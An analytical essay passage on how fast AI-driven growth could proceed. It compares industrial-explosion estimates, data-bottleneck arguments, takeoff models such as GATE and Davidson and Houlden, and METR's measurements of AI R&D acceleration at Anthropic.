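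MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a century of progress is an average across fields, so large advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for none in medicine and particle physics. They add that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments. The second reply matters more for takeoff, because a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself be enough to build a chip factory, and the broad loop needs advances in particular physical technologies.

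### From directed workers to factories that copy themselves

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how fast physical production could grow once AI can do the thinking. They expect three stages, which Davidson and MacAskill also discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

First, AI directs human workers, which brings a quick but limited gain. For example, a technician who has never repaired a certain pump could follow instructions from an AI that watches through a camera.

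In the second stage, robots replace human manual labor and build more robots, factories and power plants. Production could then double about once a year. The third stage uses atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler has long advocated, and might double production in weeks. The main evidence for this speed is that living things copy themselves within days or weeks. This shows that fast self-copying is physically possible, but not that anyone could build an industry that works this way.

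The one-year figure has firmer support. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates it from US government tables of what about 400 industries buy from one another. For instance, aluminium smelters buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses.

With only one industry, the calculation would be:

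growth rate = (1 − a − d) / b

Here a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the equipment needed for one unit of yearly output. Suppose an economy makes $100 of goods a year, uses up $50 of them as materials and energy, and spends $10 on replacements, leaving $40 for expansion. If $60 of equipment can produce $100 of goods a year, the growth rate is 40/60, or about 0.67, and output doubles in roughly a year.

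Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because new factories would have no one to staff them. Robots would fill those jobs. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

Binder's more detailed version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds costs and delays one at a time. The table shows how long output then takes to double:

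| Assumptions, each added to those above | Factories staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy cost more | 12 months | 7 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to come into use, buildings 6 | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

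None of these figures relies on new inventions beyond those needed to automate labour, so they are conservative in one respect, since AI would probably improve production methods too. But the tables group machinery into a few broad categories, which can hide the most important bottlenecks. They cannot show what happens if one irreplaceable machine, such as ASML's chip printer, takes much longer to make than the rest.

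Binder also responds to the problem of weak links. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This assumes that most people can learn the remaining task. If it requires a rare skill, the shortage would come much sooner.

### The slow start

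The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already consists largely of robots and the industries that supply them. Today's economy has few robots and makes mostly consumer goods and services. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double even if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, the rush to build robots would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factory work.

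Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world's current output of these gears would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used them.

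Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million humanoids working around the clock would supply as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers, compared with the billions of people who do physical work today. The estimate leaves out robots that help build other robots and assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion, so very capable AI might do better. But past emergencies suggest that expanding faster could be hard. Even with massive government funding, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War.

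Costs also fall as manufacturers produce more. The price of solar panels has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a fall of about 27% with each doubling of capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that robots could follow a similar path. A better design might let robots start further along such a curve, but part of the saving would still come only after factories had made large numbers of them.

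### Can AI learn physical work inside a data centre?

All these estimates assume that AI can already do the work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated AI research would make AI able to do it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed admits some of the essay's claims are bombastic, but its central argument is careful.

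Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains billions of lines of code, and a computer can check whether a program runs. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. More efficient learning would not help much, because even an AI that needs a thousandth of the usual data still needs some examples of the work.

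Researchers could try to create the missing data through simulation, but Reed sees two problems. First, they could not tell whether a skill shown in simulation would work in practice. Even in programming, software project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic grading on one popular test. Second, some information does not exist until people act. For example, researchers cannot learn from a simulation what customers will pay for a product they have never seen.

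Reed therefore expects an isolated AI laboratory to produce systems that score ever higher on its own tests but disappoint elsewhere. Broad superintelligence would still come, but through years of use across the economy. AI companies could instead build their own factories and record people working in them, but Reed points out that this would also take time and a lot of money.

This objection is stronger against the step from software to industry than against the software loop. An AI company uses its own products for AI research, so it can see directly whether a new system does that job better. AI software could therefore improve enormously while the same AI remained bad at running a chemical plant.

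### Three kinds of missing data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes this possibility seriously but reaches a different conclusion. It distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. AI may need more data of a kind it already has (quantity), better examples of skills it already has (quality), or examples of skills it lacks (coverage). For instance, an AI trained on finished financial models may never have seen the steps that produced them.

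Any of these shortages could cause significant delays before AI can do all AI research. A lack of good data already limits the gains from larger training runs. If skills learned on one task transfer poorly to others, companies may have to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job.

Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem during a software explosion, because better software achieves the same ability with less data and computation. But improving the quality of the data would become harder. Companies can now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. This is possible where answers are easier to check than to find.

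AI's own inventions create a coverage problem in its training data. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations and programs written by people. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Early in the intelligence explosion, AI will probably still learn much less efficiently than people, so a few technical papers will not be enough. It will have to write the missing material or develop better ways of learning, and both take time. Forethought calls this delay a "paradigm tax".

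Forethought thinks these problems would slow the explosion without preventing acceleration, because they would make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so each step is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of the explosion.

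This conclusion holds only if the handicap stays about the same size. If each new technique were harder to teach than the one before, the steps could stop getting shorter, just as Lambert's friction could stop the loop if it kept growing. Forethought expects a constant handicap because every new technique starts without a library. That is plausible, but some libraries might take longer to write than others.

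Forethought's argument that software gains would carry over to the wider economy rests on the difference between a trained system and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero method worked for both games. A software explosion could similarly produce a method that learns as efficiently as a person, which AI could use to learn each job from real examples. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI could learn from about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

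Companies may refuse to hand over such recordings, because their special knowledge keeps competitors away. Forethought expects many to agree if the AI trained on their data works only for them. This would protect their advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than if companies pooled their data.

Reed and Forethought both appeal to human evolution. Reed argues that evolution needed a wide variety of real problems to produce a good learner. Forethought points out that a brain shaped by hunting on the savannah can also do abstract mathematics. But our ancestors learned in the physical world from the start, whereas AI would have to move from digital tasks to physical ones. The transformer supports Forethought's case better, because researchers developed it for text and it later worked for controlling robots, although those robots still needed training data from physical tasks.

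Forethought's four-month estimate also covers only work that people already do. Recording 1,000 welders at once quickly collects centuries of welding experience. But new experiments have to be run before anyone can record their results, and observing 1,000 patients for four months does not show a drug's effects after four years.

### What AI can shorten in developing a drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine designed it with generative AI to block a protein called TNIK. McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that the drug advanced to phase 3, the last of the three usual phases of human trials, in July 2026. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in what it calls the world's first phase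 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI.

The table separates work that better thinking could shorten from waiting that would remain. The trial sizes and lengths are the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) general figures for drugs, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Step | What better thinking can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | Most of the work | Experiments to confirm that the target matters |
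| Laboratory and animal tests | Selecting candidates and planning tests | Making the substance and observing its effects |
| Phase 1: 20 to 100 people, several months | Choosing doses | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | Finding suitable patients, analysing results | Seeing whether the disease responds |
| Phase 3: 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | Planning the trial, analysing results | Treating and following many patients |
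| Approval and production | Preparing documents, planning the factory | The regulator's decision, construction |

AI can achieve a lot when it has the right data. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work that would have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, and a doctor cannot tell from a protein's structure whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

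Suppose everything before the human trials takes four years, and the trials and approval take six. If AI cut the first part to a month, the whole process would still take just over six years. A much more capable AI in 2027 might design a better molecule than rentosertib in a day, but the new molecule would have to start at phase 1.

Better thinking could do more to increase the number of successful drugs. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those that pass phase 2 also pass phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. If better predictions raised the rate to 90% in each phase, 73% would pass all three. The same number of trials would then produce more than ten times as many successful drugs, although each drug would take just as long.

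As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027, though whether AI discovered it is disputed. The lack of approvals is weak evidence about how good AI is at designing drugs, because drugs that AI designed recently are still in trials. It is better evidence of how long an advance in software takes to produce results in the physical world.

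Drugs are also unusually slow to test. Engineers can heat a new chip material to make it age faster, but doctors cannot safely speed up a patient's disease to see how a treatment will work. AI can build more chips and robots without any new drugs, so slow drug testing need not delay a takeoff. A long delay in testing a material that every advanced chip needs would matter far more, even though the material might be a tiny part of the economy.

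### What a software jump would have to bring with it

On the more optimistic estimates, AI could learn most jobs in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion, but electricity generation would take about four years to double. The physical economy could therefore start growing much faster well before it became much larger. During those years, AI would have to achieve most of its gains with existing factories and human workers. A software explosion would have much less effect if AI could not direct them well, or if companies and governments did not let it.

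Further growth would depend on whether experiments in chips, energy and robotics were quick enough, or easy enough to run in parallel, to keep up with new designs. The owners of the new factories would also have to reinvest much of what they produced. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of about every 12.

Industrial data give a reasonable idea of how fast an automated economy could grow, but not of how soon AI could learn to run one. The timing depends mainly on whether a learning method developed on digital tasks works equally well on physical ones. Developers could start testing this before any software explosion by training AI on a set of digital tasks, then measuring how much real-world experience it needs to learn an unfamiliar job in a laboratory or factory.

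## Economy-wide and software-only models compared

To simulate a takeoff, modellers have to assume values for the returns to research, how well AI labour can replace hardware, and how long things take to build. They also have to decide what to leave out. Economy-wide models allow economic growth to fund more chips, and they forecast world output. Software-only models hold hardware fixed and forecast AI progress. The two kinds of model can therefore produce widely different results without contradicting each other.

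### The 2023 model behind both

Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model covers both the economy and AI research. In the model, companies spend more on training, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks, and AI labour then speeds up research on software and chips as well as ordinary production.

The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%, and on how quickly effective compute grows while AI is helping. If the more capable AI required 10,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years. If AI's help raised the growth to 20-fold a year, it would last just over three. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

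### GATE turns investment into automation

GATE keeps Davidson's link between training compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. It adds a single planner who divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary equipment, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. Investment in AI raises effective compute, which trains more capable systems and runs more copies of them. AI then does more of the economy's work, output rises, and the planner has more to invest.

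With the default values, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That share stays the same until effective training compute has grown about 70,000-fold, although letting a model think for longer can substitute for up to about a 300-fold increase. After that, each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power to run as the easiest.

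The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do limit output, much as in Jones and Tonetti's model. But this limit disappears once AI can do every task.

Expanding hardware quickly is expensive. On the default settings, increasing the stock of computing power by a quarter within a year costs about twice as much per unit added as it would without bottlenecks, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much.

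Even so, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI describes scenarios in which the world reinvests more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI. It found that the planner's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, because the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour and AI could eventually do most of that work.

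The largest technology companies invested a little over $400 billion that year, about a sixtieth as much. Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing far too little. The gap may also exist because real investors, unlike the planner in the basic version, do not know that full automation is coming. Optional settings add this uncertainty, or make the planner undervalue research because much of its benefit goes to others. Either way, the 23% describes what an unusually well-informed and coordinated world might do, and is a poor forecast for 2027.

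GATE is also narrower than it looks, because AI never does research in it and software improves only when the planner spends more on it. The model starts with a value of r close to Davidson and Houlden's but reduces it because research labour grows proportionally less than spending. With the default values, doubling spending on software research eventually makes software only about 35% more efficient than it would otherwise have been, while doubling spending on hardware research makes hardware about 3.5 times as efficient.

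The model also leaves out robots. Tasks differ only in how much computing they need, so enough computing power can do physical work such as bricklaying without anyone building a robot. Productivity outside AI stays constant, which rules out better motors or cheaper mining. Training beyond the level needed to do every human task has no value, so the model cannot represent superintelligence. Its loop runs through money and chips and leaves out most of the whole-technology loop.

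### Davidson and Houlden start after automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start their model when AI can do all AI research. They suppose that 30 AI systems, each as capable as a person but 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Hardware then stays fixed, and better software supplies more AI labour, which improves software further.

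The simulation needs four inputs:

- The initial speed-up of software progress lies between 2 and 32 times, with a middle value of 8.
- The returns to research, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software lies between 6 and 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.
- Doubling the number of AI researchers at once doubles the speed of progress between 0.15 and 0.6 times.

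The first range draws partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement implied a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value for the middle of the range, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easiest improvements.

After each doubling of software, the simulation calculates how long the next one takes and lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero at the limit. With all four inputs at their middle values, software initially doubles every 11 days. The doubling time falls to about nine days, then lengthens once r drops below 1, about a sixth of the way to the limit. The first year contains about four years of AI progress.

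Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges. At least three years of AI progress fitted into one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years did in 18%. The same amounts of progress fitted into four months in 41% and 12% of runs. A "year of progress" includes the past contribution of hardware, which they estimate at half. Three years of AI progress therefore require six years' worth of software progress.

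These percentages depend as much on the ranges as on the equations. The simulation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experiment hardware is 1, so hardware never sets a ceiling on the speed of research. The figure for US factories would imply a ceiling of just under sixfold, which is below the simulation's middle value for the initial speed-up.

### Coding and research taste

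The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts earlier, when people still do much of the research. In the model, AI first automates coding, then develops better research taste, and finally becomes superintelligent.

In this model, research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, which determines how much each experiment contributes. Coding labour and hardware determine how many experiments a company can run. A shortage of hardware can therefore limit what AI coders add, but an AI with better taste gets more out of the same chips.

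Suppose research taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. On fixed hardware, and with the number of experiments constant, taste then rises in proportion to S^m, where S is the efficiency of software. Since ideas also become harder to find at the rate β, this gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

Better taste alone makes progress accelerate if m is larger than β. This happened in 38% of simulations that used values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators. The median time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about five years. Lifland's overall estimate was about two years, because he also considered arguments that the model leaves out.

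Whether progress accelerates is very sensitive to m, which is why acceleration was much more common in simulations that used *TasteVal*'s faster rate of improvement in research taste.

In this model, hardware grows along a path that the modellers choose in advance. A construction delay would slow AI progress, and better AI cannot shorten the delay.

The 2025 version put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

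METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether a forecast needs as much detail as the AI Futures Project's model. It uses eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out full coding automation and superhuman research taste. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. The prediction of very large gains therefore does not depend on the AI Futures Project's particular sequence of steps, although both models assume that trends continue.

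### When does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues do not simulate a timetable. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour and hardware stopped growing. In their simplest version, it would if:

returns to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of software on AI ability > 1

Ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an AI system's score. The returns to research are set at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

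Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit. This implies that productivity grew by about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. At 15% per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

The conclusion could easily change. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, while research inputs still triple, the returns to research are about 2.1, the threshold falls to 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is probably too high. A twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call these estimates very loose and a first draft.

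In a fuller version of the model, better AI also increases output (world GDP or a single company's revenue), which pays for more chips and data. These improve AI directly through larger training runs, and indirectly through more experiments and more AI researchers. The strengths of these loops add to the strength of the software loop, so progress can accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone.

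A rough calculation suggests this could matter a great deal. At 9% per point, the software loop has a strength of almost 0.6, so the other loops would have to add a little over 0.4 to bring the total to 1. If hardware takes two thirds of a company's research budget and data is ignored, each extra point would have to raise spending by about 4%. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, which would be more than enough if better AI caused most of the increase.

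However, investors finance much of the spending, and companies can buy more chips only if manufacturers produce more. The condition also does not determine how soon the acceleration would begin. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version, and they expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower.

Their framework also allows for Reed's case, in which AI gets better at AI research but not at other work. Progress could come in spurts if AI helps with only part of the research, because the rest becomes a bottleneck.

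### The models side by side

| | GATE | Davidson and Houlden | AI Futures Project | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI automates** | A growing share of all work | All AI research, from the start | Coding, then research judgement | A growing part of AI research |
| **Held fixed** | Productivity outside AI | Hardware | The path of hardware growth | Hardware and human labour, in the simplest version |
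| **Elasticity of substitution** | About 0.6 between tasks | 1 between AI labour and hardware | Taste multiplies the value of experiments | No single value assumed |
| **Delays** | Fast expansion costs more | Training time, in one variant | Those implied by the hardware path | None |
| **Limits** | Ceilings on software, chips and heat | 6 to 16 years of progress from software | Physical limits | None in the estimate |
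| **Output measured** | World output, investment, tasks automated | Years of AI progress per year | Dates of AI milestones | Whether progress sustains its own acceleration |
| **Headline result** | 23% world growth in 2027 | 57% chance of three years in one, 18% of ten | Coding automated 3 to 5 years later than in the group's earlier model | About 9% per point, against a threshold of 15% |

### What happens if the chips stop coming

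Suppose the world's stock of AI hardware had stopped growing at the start of 2025, with worn-out chips replaced but no others added.

In GATE, automation would fall far short of the default path. Software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient, so the 2025 stock of computing hardware could eventually do the equivalent of 10³² calculations a year. Using all of it for one year would train AI that can do about 70% of tasks. Training AI for every task would take a century and leave no computing power to run it. GATE's written explanation instead gives a ceiling of 100,000-fold, which would cut the training time to ten years. Growth would be slower, and investing would bring smaller gains.

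Holding hardware fixed would not change Davidson and Houlden's results, because they already assume that it is fixed once AI has automated research. Letting hardware grow would raise their estimates. With their middle values, ten times as much hardware for experiments would double the speed of software progress. If the new chips also ran ten times as many AI researchers, progress would be about four times as fast.

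A construction delay also affects the two models differently. GATE represents building time only indirectly, by making rapid expansion more expensive according to a two-year timescale based on chip factories. If that timescale doubled to four years, spending that would have doubled the stock of computing power within a year would increase it only about 1.4-fold. AI would then automate fewer tasks, output would grow more slowly, and later investment would be lower. The same delay has no effect in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, because its loop doesn't involve factories.

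Training time is the delay that could matter in their simulation. They tested a variant in which developers use part of each software gain to shorten training, and the probabilities changed by no more than about two percentage points. But this variant assumes that training can keep getting shorter. Ord points out that the acceleration cannot last if it can't. If training always took at least a month, AI that improved software every nine days would spend much of the month working with an outdated model.

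### How far to trust the numbers

The models are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. For example, GATE's default ceiling on software gains is 10,000-fold. Davidson and Houlden treat each tenfold gain as a year of AI progress, so under that ceiling their simulation could produce at most about four years of progress. The 18% chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year would drop to zero. Neither ceiling was measured directly. GATE's users can choose anything from 50-fold to a hundred-million-fold, and Davidson and Houlden call their own estimate of the ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty.

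Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share sources. GATE and the simulation by Davidson and Houlden both take their estimates of returns to software research from the 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, and both measure progress in effective compute, as Davidson did in 2023. An error in the estimates or the measure would affect every model that uses it. Running a simulation thousands of times shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results, but adds no information about the inputs themselves.

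The software-only models leave out research funding and the speed at which people outside the laboratory adopt the results. "Ten years of AI progress in one" could therefore leave most hospitals and building sites unchanged for some time. The economy-wide approach includes spending and the gradual automation of work, but GATE's treatment of software is too crude to show whether AI researchers could start an explosion. GATE's high growth rates are not evidence against a software loop. They are also not evidence that physical production could keep up, because the model does not include robots.

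A combined model would need to let AI do research, earn revenue and build hardware, each with its own delay. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues have worked out conditions for growth in such a network of sectors, but few estimates exist for the model's parameters. According to Whitfill and Cunningham, the most uncertain relationship is how much an increase in AI ability speeds up the improvement of algorithms. AI companies could measure this directly by comparing what the same research team achieves with an older model and with a newer one.

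## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies already use their own models for much of their research. The most detailed attempt so far to measure how much this speeds up the work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staff surveys, data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

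### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

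The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

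The result also depends on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend.

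Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

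METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

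### A change of training method as the cause

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments by a pseudonymous writer that dates from 2024, suggests another explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, trained by this method to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

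Epoch AI also found that several measures of AI ability began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived, though its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused this. A company's pace can therefore double, and stay doubled for a year or more, without much help from AI. The same explanation would account for the drop in METR's estimate to 1.4 across all developers, since the earlier period in that comparison already includes OpenAI's faster pace.

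METR's conclusions are compatible with this explanation, because METR credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high since the change began. A new training method raises the pace once, whereas AI that contributes more with each generation should raise it again. Scores from 2027 will therefore do more to distinguish the two explanations than further analysis of the 2026 scores.

### From lines of code to research progress

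Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

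Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much more research the extra code implies, though some colleagues there disagree with the result. The simplest version of the calculation is:

researcher's output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half, which includes thinking, writing and discussion. Eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8.

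This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The true value is unknown, but Kwa shows that it hardly matters:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Gain in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets easier. An eightfold rise in code then means AI has made coding far faster, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day on it, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel when the rise in code is about eightfold.

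The value of β matters much more. The simple formula gives a gain of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time on code, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the middle of the answers people gave.

The calculation can also fail because a line of code may be worth less in 2026 than in 2024. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers' finished changes were about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI, though with only ten developers the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, the gain per researcher falls to about twofold.

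But AI writing longer code than people do cannot explain the whole rise in code per person. At the end of 2025, code per person was 2.5 times its earlier level. It reached 5.8 times that level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so the switch from human-written to AI-written code could not have caused much of the later increase.

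A harder problem is that line counts include code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR have made web pages for watching their AI agents run and a chart showing how a project's tasks depend on one another. These are nice to have, but each line counts as much as a line of a better training algorithm. People may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5.

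Producing more code can also create a backlog in review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer takes some of the load off human reviewers. Anthropic tested it on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website.

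Even researchers who produce 2.8 times as much still need computing power for experiments. To allow for this, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. Models also improve because their training runs grow, and AI coders do not speed up that growth. If software and training compute contributed equally to progress before, making software progress 1.8 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, well short of METR's 1.9.

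Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra is employed by METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress can double only if software progress more than doubles. Software progress would have to triple if compute and software contribute equally, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment hardware matter equally for software progress, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after a year the required increase in labour is larger, perhaps tenfold.

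Cotra's figure of 10 is four times Kwa's 2.5, but it describes the autumn of 2026 rather than the spring, and Kwa counts only the benefit of coding agents. Even so, that is a lot to attribute to about half a year of improvement in AI. With more hardware for experiments or a better training method, a smaller gain in labour would be enough to explain METR's result.

### Surveys and controlled trials

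In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research employees was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Cotra cites informal reports of about a twelvefold increase with later internal models.

The meaning of "fourfold" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its employees could instead do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers a gain of that kind very unlikely. An employee could honestly report a fourfold gain under a much weaker definition, such as finishing a favourite task four times as fast.

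People can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's early trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Partly for this reason, a review by METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

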